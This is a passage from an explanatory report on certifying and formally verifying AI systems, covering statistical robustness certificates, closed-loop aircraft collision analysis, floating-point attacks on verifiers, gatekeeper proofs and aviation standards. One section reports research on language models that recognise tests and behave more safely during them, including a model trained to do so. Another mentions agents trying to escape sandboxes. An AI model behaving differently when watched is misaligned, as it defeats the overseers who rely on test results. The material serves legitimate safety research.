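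Nobody can calculate *p* exactly for a large network, so testers estimate it by sampling, and the zero-failure bound applies again. They use a small first sample to pick the label. If 299 further noisy copies all receive that label, *p* is at least 0.99 with 95% confidence. If ten times as many copies all received it, the bound would rise to 0.999, but the radius would grow only to about 1.55.

Within that radius, the guarantee holds even if an attacker chooses the disturbance. It does not establish that the label is correct, and each picture needs its own calculation. It also applies only to the smoothed classifier, which is slow because each answer takes hundreds or thousands of runs. Adding more noise increases the radius for a given *p*, but it also makes the pictures harder to recognise, which lowers *p*. The method is hard to apply to text because adding a little noise to a word does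 not usually produce another word.

### A proposed certificate based on RoMA

In April 2026, Levy and Perl of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem proposed in *Bounding the Black Box* that high-risk AI systems should need a statistical certificate before deployment. They observe that neither the EU's AI Act nor NIST's risk framework quantifies acceptable risk. Their two-stage scheme separates choosing an acceptable level of risk from checking that a system meets it.

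In stage one, the responsible public authority sets an acceptable failure probability, δ, and a range of disturbances, ε, such as the amount of glare a camera should tolerate. Levy and Perl compare δ to a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society will accept in return for mobility. They want the authority, rather than developers, to set δ after public debate. The authority and the developer would work out ε together.

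In stage two, the developer measures the system with RoMA, a method that Levy and Katz introduced in *RoMA* (2021). For a single picture it works like this:

1. Make many randomly disturbed copies, all within ε of the picture.
2. Run the system on each copy and record the highest score that it gives to any wrong label.
3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, and if they don't, try to transform them so that they do.
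4. Use the fitted distribution to calculate the probability that a wrong label's score crosses the level that counts as a failure.

*gRoMA* (2023) describes a tool that extends this to a whole category, such as "pedestrian". The tool draws random pictures from the category, keeps the ones that the system classifies correctly, runs RoMA on each and averages the results. It then uses Hoeffding's inequality to add a margin for sampling error. The system passes if the resulting upper limit is no higher than δ. The test does not require access to the system's weights, so an outside body could repeat it.

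*Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (2025) compared RoMA with an exact method on networks small enough for the exact method to finish within 24 hours. The results differed by no more than 1%. RoMA's formal guarantee requires normally distributed scores, but the scores for sentences with random typing errors often failed the test for a normal distribution. In an exhaustive check, the estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the true values.

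Accuracy of this kind is adequate if δ is a few per cent. But Levy and Perl's worked example, an automatic emergency braking system, uses the aviation target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, and an error of one percentage point is ten million times that. In a normal distribution, a tail probability of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to a point six standard deviations from the centre, while a sample of a thousand scores seldom reaches much beyond three. The result would therefore depend on the fitted curve staying accurate where there is no data.

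Hoeffding's inequality leads to an even larger obstacle. For a margin of *t* at 99% confidence, it requires

n = ln(100)/(2t²)

pictures. A margin of 0.01 takes about 23,000 pictures, which is feasible. A margin of 10⁻⁹ takes about 2.3 × 10¹⁸, or 73,000 years of testing at a million pictures a second. The units don't match either, because RoMA measures failures per disturbed picture and the target is per hour. A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 36,000 an hour, so if every misread picture counted as a failure, the target per picture would be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴.

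Levy and Perl call the example a proof of concept and do not report a measured failure rate or a number of pictures. The example splits the permitted risk among glare, lens damage and sensor noise, weighting each by how often the car would encounter it. This is a sensible way to turn a general safety target into separate tests, but the example does not show that any braking system could pass them.

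The certificate also does not cover ordinary mistakes, because gRoMA starts only from pictures that the system already gets right. A braking system that missed one pedestrian in 20 in clear conditions could still pass if its correct detections were stable. A regulator who adopted the scheme would need to limit such errors separately. With that limit and a realistic δ, a published threshold would improve on a developer's general assurance, since anyone able to run the system could repeat the test and refute the certificate.

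### Changed conditions and deliberate attacks

Levy and Perl's certificate covers neither attacks nor inputs unlike those in the sample. The developer also needs a new certificate after materially changing the system or using it in a new setting. These conditions are hard to meet in practice.

Waymo's crash comparison covers only surface streets because the company had driven too few freeway miles for a comparison there. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars entered a closed construction zone on a California freeway. In a separate incident, a car tried to get around police vehicles that were slowing traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway operations an "imminent hazard" and barred them on 11 November, as Sataua reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo said the incidents caused no collisions or injuries. It had already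 made corrections after similar incidents in May. The excellent record on surface streets may well be accurate, but it contained little information about how the cars would handle closed freeway lanes.

The system being tested also changes. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's constant updates make it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles driven by earlier versions. Waymo pools the results of many software releases because separating them would leave too few miles for each release. Any company that frequently updates its product must choose between a large sample of several versions and a small sample of the current one.

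Attackers deliberately violate the sampling assumption by searching for inputs that cause failures. If a system fails on 1 in 1,000 random inputs, an attacker who tries 2,995 random inputs has a 95% chance of finding a failure, by the same formula that gave the zero-failure bound. A more skilful search needs fewer attempts. If the system always responds the same way to the same input, the attacker can keep reusing one that fails. A failure rate from ordinary use therefore puts no limit on the failure rate under attack. The defender needs a guarantee that holds for every input in a region, which smoothing or exhaustive proof can provide.

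### Models that recognise a test

A test sample is also misleading if the system treats test cases differently from real ones. This was Apollo Research's reason for not relying on its own results for Claude 4.6.

Language models carry information about whether a prompt is a test or typical of real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six models to separate the two kinds of prompt. For every model, the classifier scored above 0.7 at the best layer, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given one prompt of each kind, it would rank them correctly more than 70% of the time. The result does not show that the models act on the distinction.

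*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews recent work and finds mixed evidence on whether models act on their awareness of being tested. Models that remark on being tested often behave more safely than models that don't. But when Knecht and colleagues (2026) added such remarks to the written reasoning of open-weight models, or removed them, the answers changed little or not at all. A similar intervention in an earlier experiment by Schoen and colleagues (2025) did change how often models took covert actions. Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) suggest that what a model learns about evaluations in training may make it behave more safely even if it never mentions a test. If they are right, testers cannot determine how much of a good result comes from the test itself by counting the remarks.

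A statistical guarantee can become much weaker if the model recognises when it is being tested. Suppose a model never fails a test that it recognises, and it recognises 90% of them. Only about 300 of 2,995 clean trials then provide information about real use, so the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. If the model recognises every test, the trials support no limit. Running more tests of the same kind doesn't solve the problem unless someone knows what share the model recognises.

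Testers can make their cases more realistic, for example by copying them from real use, but a capable model may still detect the remaining differences. They can also adjust the model's internal activity. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. An outside auditor would need access to the model's internals to do this, and developers seldom grant it.

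## What a proof does not cover

A proof covers every input in a specified set, so it holds even if the model can recognise when it is being tested. But a verifier checks a mathematical description of the system against a property that someone chose. The property may be the wrong one, the description may leave out the system's surroundings, and the program that runs may not match the description.

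### The specification gap

A specification gap exists when the property a developer proves is not the one users depend on. For example, a proof of local robustness shows that a network's label for a picture stays the same under small disturbances. In experiments, researchers start from pictures whose correct labels they know. Nobody has labelled the pictures a car's camera takes on the road, so a robustness proof for these cannot show that the label is correct. Even a network that labels every picture "pedestrian" is robust to disturbances of any size. If a network mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, the proof guarantees that it will make the same mistake in slightly different light.

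According to CEA-List's *Verification of neural networks*, the usual benchmark problems for verifiers come from a narrow class far removed from what industrial users need. A specification can also be too strict, as was the rule behind nearly all the counterexamples in the 2017 ACAS Xu work.

With a language model, people mostly want to know that it causes no harm, and no agreed formal statement of that exists. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose mathematical guarantees of safety for advanced AI, but they concede that "harm" and "causation" are both hard to formalise in general. One approach compares what happens if the model answers with what happens if it does nothing:

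Pr(harm | answer) − Pr(harm | no answer) ≤ δ.

Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan of a British research programme, gives a bound of this kind as an example of a specification. To apply it to a chatbot, someone must decide which events count as harm and estimate what readers will do with each answer, since an explanation of how a lock works, for example, is useful to both locksmiths and burglars.

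Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, considers the difficulty of formally modeling harm from misinformation. Someone who reads a chatbot's answer might post it online, put it in a speech or email it to a stranger, so the people building the model would not know whose minds to include. An authentic photograph can mislead when someone presents it out of context, so knowing that an answer is true does not settle whether it is harmful. Even people who know all the facts may disagree about what counts as harm, for example when a doctor gives a patient a blunt prognosis.

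Developers can prove that a system follows a narrower rule, such as never outputting a phrase from a fixed list. The proof would be valid, but an output that paraphrased a forbidden phrase would still satisfy the rule.

Agents make the problem harder because they act on other systems. In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a supporter of "proof-carrying code" (programs that come with a proof of their own correctness) writes that a programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. But proving that it never triggers an unknown bug in a database server somewhere on the internet would require an exact description of every system the program might reach, including the bugs nobody has found.

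### The environment gap

The ACAS Xu proofs of 2017 covered single outputs of the networks, but whether two aircraft collide depends on a long series of outputs and on how the aircraft move between outputs. Engineers call an analysis of the network alone "open-loop" and an analysis of the network together with the aircraft "closed-loop".

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the 45 networks in a closed loop. They made the conditions easy. The sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows each instruction exactly and at once, and the other aircraft flies straight at constant speed. A real system has to cope with worse conditions, so it should at least be safe in these. They counted it as a failure if the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally at the same altitude. Their method works backwards from such failures:

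1. Divide all the possible near-collisions into small cells by position, speed and heading. The first attempt used 1,267,200 cells.
2. For each cell, calculate where the two aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on those earlier positions, rounded to a grid, and discard any position where the advice would have sent the aircraft somewhere else.
4. Repeat, one second at a time. If no positions remain, the near-collision cannot happen. If the trail leads back beyond 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles), where the system starts giving advice, it describes a complete encounter that ends in a near-collision.
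5. Replay that encounter without the rounding, to check that the original system also fails.

The search usually found a real failure in less than a minute. In one encounter, the system ordered a turn as soon as the other aircraft came into range, but its own aircraft was so slow that they nearly collided anyway. An open-loop proof that the network orders a turn would have been true but would not have ruled out this near-collision. In another encounter, the aircraft was already moving out of the path of a faster one behind it and would have been in no danger without the system, but the system steered it back into that path.

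Bak and Tran also tried random simulation under the same ideal conditions. In batches of 1.5 million encounters at constant altitude, they found an average of 17 near-collisions per batch, or about 1 in 88,000 encounters. When the aircraft were also closing vertically, the average was 0.07, so most batches had none.

They then looked for conditions in which the system is safe. They proved that a version that rounds its inputs never allows a near-collision for an aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. They found a failure in the original system at 964 feet per second.

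These results concern an early prototype, but they show how much a proof depends on its assumptions about the surroundings. Bak and Tran acknowledge that the system would clearly be unsafe against a faster aircraft that manoeuvred to cause a collision, so even a closed-loop proof has to assume something about how others behave. For a self-driving car, the assumptions would have to cover pedestrians and other drivers.

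### The implementation gap

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round off the rest. The common "double-precision" format keeps 53 binary digits. The number 2⁵³ + 1 needs 54, so a computer that rounds down stores it as 2⁵³. As a result, the order of a calculation can change its answer:

(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0

(2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1

*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) uses the first of these sums to explain a weakness in current verifiers. These verifiers prove properties of the network as an exact mathematical function, but the deployed network runs in rounded arithmetic. A network adds up thousands of products, and different chips and software libraries add them in different orders. With rounding, the order can change the total, so the same network can give slightly different scores on two machines, or even in two runs on one machine.

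A proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not hold on a computer that rounds. Suppose a car brakes when the output of one unit in its neural network exceeds ½, and that unit computes (2⁵³ + x) − 2⁵³. For x = 1, the exact result is 1, so a verifier that uses exact arithmetic would prove that the car brakes. A computer that uses double-precision arithmetic and adds in the order written rounds 2⁵³ + 1 to 2⁵³ and gets 0, so the car does not brake.

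Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can exploit floating-point rounding errors in practice. For a trained network and a complete verifier, they built a search that efficiently finds inputs for which the verifier's robustness claims are false. They also designed networks whose weights cause an incomplete verifier to give wrong results. The mathematics behind both kinds of verifier was sound, but neither accounted properly for rounding.

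Jia and Rinard conclude that a verifier must model rounding accurately or conservatively. A conservative verifier adds the largest possible rounding error to its bounds. This makes little difference when a proof succeeds by a wide margin. In the earlier worked example, the output stayed at least 0.5 below its limit, and rounding errors on numbers of that size are far too small to push it past the limit. Rounding could erase a margin of one billionth, however, because single-precision arithmetic, which many networks use, keeps only about seven decimal digits.

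Another remedy is to specify the software that runs the network. Networks consist of standard operators, such as matrix multiplication and ReLU, and companies often pass networks between tools in a format called ONNX. If the definition of an operator is ambiguous, two tools may run the same file differently. A working group that includes Airbus and Thales is developing a "safe profile" of ONNX with exact operator definitions. Critical Software's *Dependable AI* describes two papers from this group, both accepted for publication in 2026. For each operator, the researchers write a mathematical definition and a detailed implementation, and prove that the implementation agrees with the definition. They can then extract C code that keeps the proved behaviour.

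The group intends the result as a reference implementation. Companies will still want faster code for their own chips. They can test that code against the reference, but a test covers only the inputs they try. If the mathematical definition uses exact numbers, someone must also prove a bound on the rounding error.

*TAO* (2025) accepts small numerical differences. It sets a tolerance for each operator in the network, so an outsider with a different chip can check whether a provider's result is close enough. If it isn't, the procedure traces the dispute to a single operator. This can show a regulator that the provider ran the network it claimed to run, but not that the network gives good answers.

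### The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

Dalrymple and colleagues want to bring the surroundings and the specification into the guarantee itself. They call a system "guaranteed safe" if it has a quantitative safety guarantee built from three components:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system affects the world outside it. Since nobody knows exactly how the world works, it can be a set of models. It has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution.
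- A *safety specification* describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. It should reflect how much risk society will accept, ideally after collective deliberation.
- A *verifier* produces a certificate, which others can audit, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

If W is the set of world models, S the specification and δ the acceptable risk, one form of the guarantee is

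for every w in W, Pr_w(the system's effects violate S) ≤ δ.

A proof that the system never violates S is the special case δ = 0. The closed-loop ACAS Xu analysis is a small example of the approach. It uses the equations of flight as its world model, the 500-foot separation as its specification, and the backward search as its verifier.

Dalrymple and colleagues begin their case for the proposal with the weakness of testing. Testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got round its safeguards within a day. Someone could plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to find without knowing the trigger. A capable system might behave well only in tests. Advanced AI will also change the world it operates in, so they think developers should expect conditions in use to differ from those in testing. They argue that AI may soon be as critical to safety as aircraft or nuclear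 power plants, and that its developers should then have to meet standards at least as strict. They note that about 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that engineers brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade once they had a better theory.

The proposal can also avoid the problem that large neural networks are too big to verify. In the comments on Dickson's post, Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the proposal, describes asking an untrusted AI for a design and a proof that the design meets a given goal. A small trusted program would check the proof, so nobody would need to understand the AI itself. Max Tegmark, another co-author, describes a different approach in the talk *Provably Safe AI*. In what he calls a toy example, his group trained a network to add numbers, used an automated method to turn what it had learned into Python code, and proved that the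 code adds any numbers correctly.

### Objections and replies

Dickson objects that a proof is about symbols, not the physical world. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. This guaranteed that bugs would not make the software fail, but not that the rover would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about 20% of the risk to software. Dickson adds that structural engineers, whose success with bridges the proposal cites, calculate estimates, not guarantees.

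The proposal's definition allows an upper limit on the probability of failure, so Dickson goes too far in reading the proposal as a promise of zero failures. But that limit also depends on the world model. If the model leaves out something important, the true probability may exceed the limit.

Omohundro replies that physicists already have a complete theory of everyday phenomena, and that each branch of engineering has formal models grounded in it. Another commenter answers that nobody can derive most large-scale behaviour from that theory. Someone who knew only quantum field theory and had never seen water freeze could not predict the forms that ice takes under pressure. Engineers fill such gaps with measurements and safety margins, which are useful but not proofs. Omohundro's better argument is that engineers can build a system that is easy to verify, so they don't have to verify whatever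 system they already have.

Dickson argues that to prove a DNA sequence harmless, scientists would have to simulate its effects on a whole human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A commenter on Dickson's post calls this argument a straw man, because Tegmark and Omohundro had proposed only a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Such a machine looks much more feasible, but it would not stop someone from making a dangerous pathogen missing from its list of prohibited pathogens. Dalrymple and colleagues did have the broader goal of keeping the risk of harmful uses below a set limit, and Dickson's objection to that goal stands.

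Dickson also doubts that outsiders could check such guarantees. A customer who receives a proof about a chatbot cannot tell whether the chatbot they are using is the one in the proof. He expects verification to require continuous physical inspections, which AI companies are unlikely to accept. Ammann lists this among the programme's open problems and suggests that work on cryptographic proofs, secure hardware and supply chains could help. A regulator who accepts a proof today has to solve this problem separately, for example by inspecting the deployed system.

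Dickson expected AI to help prove theorems, but not to help model the world or write specifications until it was too late. Omohundro cited predictions that AI would prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and thought this would "open the floodgates" for safety applications. The prediction about theorem proving was right, and AI theorem proving has made a large difference to software, but guarantees about the physical world remain much harder to obtain.

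### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme in 2026

The largest test of these ideas has been Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its first director was David Dalrymple, lead author of the 2024 proposal. Its aims were to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

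In November 2025, ARIA dropped a plan to fund specialised AI systems for its Safeguarded AI programme. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary frontier models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA later cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page explains that the programme was based on the assumption that high-risk AI might not become openly available, and that this proved wrong.

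Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, published the new plan in May 2026. She writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now focuses on tools that let many AI agents write and check proofs, and on using those tools for cybersecurity. It moved the £18 million once meant for specialised AI into the tools. By December 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Their targets include software that contains AI agents and code on millions of Android devices.

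Some of the original research continues. ARIA's *Funded projects* page still listed an Oxford project on the formal certification of AI agents as active in September 2026, and Ammann hopes to return to physical systems such as energy networks as the tools improve. The programme, which is due to end in late 2027, now focuses mainly on proving properties of software, where the specification and the surroundings are easiest to state exactly.

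### Cheaper proofs and the software around a model

Until recently, few organisations could afford to verify ordinary software. The seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, has only 9,300 lines of code but took about 27 person-years to verify, or roughly 340 lines per person-year. CompCert, a verified compiler, took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof.

AI has made proofs easier to find. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for cybersecurity projects, cites a 2025 benchmark with 12,504 formal specifications. General-purpose language models had to write a program for each specification and prove that the program met it. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. These figures are more than a year old, and models have improved a great deal since.

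Ammann, in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), describes a larger example. Earlier in 2026, a team that develops Lean used general-purpose AI to translate zlib, a compression library found on nearly every computer, into Lean. They proved that

for every file x, decompress(compress(x)) = x.

When a small program called a kernel checks every step of a proof, users do not have to trust the AI that found it. The kernel rejects an invalid proof no matter who or what wrote it. This is a stronger check than most neural network verifiers offer, since their users usually have to trust the whole verifier. Users still have to trust the kernel, and ARIA suggests verifying proof checkers as a possible project.

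Cheaper proofs are useful for AI safety because a developer can verify the software around a model without verifying the model. Suppose an agent can act only through a gatekeeper program *G*, which blocks any request outside a set *A* of permitted actions. The developer proves that

for every model output m, G(m) lies in A.

The proof covers every possible output, so it holds whatever the model's size, and even if the model recognises tests or tries to escape. A developer could apply the same method to the sandbox in which an agent runs, the program that grants it permissions or the software that records its actions. A US defence programme called HACMS provides good evidence that verified software can resist attack. Between 2012 and 2017, it built verified flight-control software, including software for a manned helicopter, and expert attackers could not break it.

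The guarantee covers only what *A* excludes. An agent with permission to send email can send a fraudulent email without breaking the rule. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to build verified software, but says this is no substitute for work on the safety of AI itself.

Attackers can also bypass verified code. A compiler may introduce a bug absent from the source code, and a chip may leak information. ARIA estimates that only 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks comes from attacks on code alone, without methods such as phishing or tampering with suppliers. Even perfect proofs for all the world's software would not prevent the rest. ARIA therefore plans to have an independent team attack the verified systems. In each eight-week cycle, the builders spend six weeks writing and verifying software, the attackers spend one week trying to break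 it, and the builders spend the last week reviewing the results and choosing a new target.

AI has done less to make specifications easier to get right. The 2025 benchmark gave models the specifications. The zlib property is a good one, but a program that copied each file without compressing it would satisfy it too. The property also does not specify what happens when someone decompresses a maliciously altered file. A person has to think of the further properties that users need if they care about file size or security.

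As AI writes more of the proofs, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions behind them. Her programme is funding tools that help people examine both by showing them edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. AI can also help draft a specification, but someone who understands what the system is for still has to decide whether the specification is the right one.

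## How certifiers and auditors weigh the evidence

A certifier seldom receives one proof or test result that settles whether a system is dependable enough. Developers in safety-critical industries often submit an assurance case instead. This is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it and records what could defeat the claim. It has four parts:

- The claim is a statement about a particular version of the system under stated conditions.
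- The evidence consists of proofs, test results, logs and other records.
- The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.
- A defeater is a reason to doubt the claim or the argument.

Some defeaters (reasons to doubt a claim) are evidence that the claim is false, such as a series of failures in use. Others mean only that the existing evidence doesn't support the claim. For example, if the test images were also in the training data, the system may still work, but the test is no longer good evidence that it does. For each defeater, the developer can supply evidence that removes it, narrow the claim so that the defeater no longer applies, or record it as a remaining risk for the certifier to accept or refuse.

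### A short case for a runway detector

Suppose a company wants to fit aircraft with a camera and a neural network that draws a box around the runway. Other software uses the box to work out the aircraft's position. The company claims that in daylight and clear weather at 20 listed airports, the network misplaces the box without warning the crew on fewer than 1 in 1,000 approaches. It argues that small disturbances cannot move the box far, that errors were rare in tests, and that the network performs as well in service as it did in testing.

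A robustness proof supports the first part of the argument. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), in *Verification for Object Detection*, describe such proofs for a small runway detector. The team, from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, measures a box by its "intersection over union" (IoU), which is the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover. A perfect box scores 1. For a picture x, a set Ω of disturbed copies and a threshold t, the property is

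for every x′ in Ω, IoU(predicted box for x′, true box) ≥ t.

An ordinary verifier first finds the range within which each edge of the predicted box can move. A second program then calculates the lowest IoU those ranges allow. Suppose the true box is 10 pixels square and each predicted edge can be off by one pixel. The worst case is an 8-by-8 box inside the true one, with an IoU of 64/100 = 0.64, which passes a threshold of 0.5. If each edge can be off by two pixels, the worst case is 36/100 = 0.36 and the proof fails.

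Cohen and colleagues used 40 synthetic pictures of one airport, Reykjavík, in clear weather. They allowed random noise of at most 0.002 per pixel, or about half a brightness level. A proof like this doesn't show what happens in glare or at another airport. The IoU threshold is another possible defeater, because a box covering only half the runway has an IoU of 0.5 and may be too inaccurate for calculating the aircraft's position.

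Test statistics cover a wider range of conditions. If 2,995 independent approaches produced no unflagged error, the zero-failure bound would support the claimed rate with 95% confidence. Thousands of frames from a few landings would not be enough, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and so are not independent.

*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) uses a different statistical method, which adds a safety margin to each predicted box. In a simple version, the testers take 999 new pictures and measure how much each box must grow to contain the whole runway. They use the 990th smallest of these amounts as the margin. For the next picture from the same source, the enlarged box has at least a 99% chance of containing the whole runway.

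That guarantee applies to one picture, whereas the company's claim is about a whole approach. A camera that takes ten pictures a second takes 600 during a one-minute approach, so a 1% error rate would mean six bad boxes on average. The test also provides little evidence about approaches unlike those in the sample.

The claim also depends on warnings, so the company needs evidence about the monitor that issues them. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) presents a monitor that checks whether the predicted runway corners fit the runway's known geometry. It can detect a faulty prediction without having the correct answer to compare it with, although the network's uncertainty estimates were slightly overconfident on ordinary images. Corners predicted on a parallel runway of the same size might still pass the check. In *Mechanistic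 Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin and Beyer Bruvik (2026) propose monitoring the network's internal representation for signs that an image lies outside the model's scope.

Service records can test the assumption that real approaches resemble the sample. The aircraft could log each box alongside its position from existing landing aids. Fifteen unflagged errors in 5,000 landings would be strong evidence against the claim, since a system that only just met the claimed error rate would average five. A clean record is open to doubt if pilots switched the system off in difficult light, or if the company updated the network halfway through. The first certifier has no service record unless the system has already flown in a trial where nobody relied on it.

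### Formal methods in conventional aviation software

Aviation regulators already have rules for accepting proofs about ordinary software. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recognise the standard DO-178C as a way to show that airborne software meets their requirements. It has five levels of rigour, including level A for software whose failure could contribute to a catastrophe, level D for software whose failure would have minor effects, and level E for software with no effect on safety.

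DO-333, a supplement published in 2011, lets developers use formal analysis in place of some reviews and tests. The developer must write the properties in a notation with an exact mathematical meaning, show that the method is sound, and state and justify every assumption. If the proof concerns the source code, the developer must also show that the compiled program keeps the proved properties. Some tests on the real aircraft computer are still required because a proof about a program does not cover the hardware.

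Neural networks fit poorly into this system. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain why from the viewpoint of three aerospace companies. Developers following DO-178C are expected to trace each piece of code to a requirement and measure how much of the code their tests exercise. Nobody can trace a single weight to a requirement. Measuring coverage is useful for conventional programs because unexercised code may hide a fault or an unintended function. But every input to a neural network exercises all the neurons to some degree, so one test can achieve 100% coverage and reveal almost nothing about such problems.

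### The European and American approaches to machine learning

EASA began by writing general standards. Its central idea is "learning assurance", a set of planned activities to show that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the resulting model performs well enough on new inputs. EASA set out detailed objectives in a March 2024 concept paper. For example, developers should keep test data separate from training data, test the network in bad weather, and check that converting it for the aircraft's computer has not damaged its properties.

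One objective calls for a "generalisation bound", a limit on how much worse the network may do in operation than in development. The paper gives a classical formula for the gap:

gap < √[(d·ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N].

Here N is the number of training examples, δ is the permitted chance that the bound is wrong, and d measures the complexity of the patterns that the type of network can learn. With d = 10,000, which is small for a neural network, the bound for a million examples allows a gap of up to 23 percentage points. Reducing this to one point would take about 1.2 billion examples. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for large models and lets developers use a large separate test set instead. For a one-point margin, Hoeffding's inequality requires a test set of about 23,000 pictures.

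EASA considers formal methods promising for showing robustness but notes that they seem limited to local evaluations. It expects they will be needed to check that conversion has preserved the network's properties. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a 2023 study with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, applied formal methods to a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings. The methods helped check stability and robustness, but the tools needed further development to handle larger models.

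The FAA has built its approach from individual applications. Collins proposed a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. It chose this function because a mistake would have little effect on safety, which put it at level D. Collins described the network's operating conditions, training data and test results. The FAA agreed on a method for showing compliance and recorded it in an "issue paper", a document for resolving new certification questions case by case.

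Both authorities want to start with networks that stop learning before they enter service, and with less critical functions. Neither relaxes its requirements just because a network is part of a larger system. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially not accept machine learning in items at levels A or B. A network that helps a pilot check the runway might qualify, but one that the aircraft relies on to land by itself probably would not.

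EASA and the FAA disagree more about what evidence to emphasise. EASA's objectives cover the whole development process, while the FAA wants proof of what the finished network does. In meetings with industry, FAA officials listed characteristics that developers should turn into requirements, including expected error, sensitivity to changes in the input, and behaviour outside the intended operating conditions. The FAA's emphasis makes sense for neural networks, since a careful training process can still produce a bad network. But a certifier also needs records of the process to know whether the test data were independent.

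An international committee is writing a common standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The draft covers only levels C and D because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B. In August 2025, SAE and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target publication date of June 2026.

European rules are also still in preparation. EASA published its first proposal in November 2025, and comments closed in March 2026. In September, the agency had not yet published its responses, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular parts of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) also released a draft of its next concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and operations where no human may be present.

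Developers still have to work out how to meet many of these objectives. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that no regulatory guidelines specify which tools and methods to use. This lets developers adopt better methods, but two companies could submit very different evidence for the same objective. EASA's approach does make clear when existing evidence is no longer sufficient. If a company wants to use an approved runway detector at a new airport, it has to collect suitable data and repeat much of the testing, including the robustness tests.

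### The international standard for robustness proofs

ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), describes how to use formal methods on neural networks in any industry. The user follows the usual steps of modeling the system, specifying the property and running a verifier.

The user must also define the domain, the set of inputs the network may receive. For a face-recognition system, this could include the minimum size of a face in pixels and how much of it must be visible. The standard covers four kinds of property:

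- Stability is how far the output stays the same when the input changes.
- Sensitivity is how far the output varies when the input changes.
- Relevance is how much each input affects the output compared with the others.
- Reachability is whether an AI agent can reach a given set of states, such as a collision.

The standard distinguishes local properties, which apply near one sample input, from global properties, which apply to all possible inputs. Global properties are easier to define when each input has a clear meaning, as in aircraft collision avoidance, than when the inputs are pixels. The standard provides a method but sets no threshold for passing, so a developer who reports following it may have proved something useful or something trivial. A certifier still needs to see the domain, the property and the number of inconclusive results.

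Some industries have no agreed way to use neural networks in safety functions. Chemical manufacturing and other process industries follow IEC 61511 for "safety instrumented systems", which bring a process to a safe state when, for example, a temperature rises too high. Fink, Adiego and colleagues point out in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* that this standard does not consider neural networks for these systems. They found only a few standards that address machine learning in safety-critical uses, including ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles and the technical report ISO/IEC 5469. These recommend formal methods for high-risk systems.

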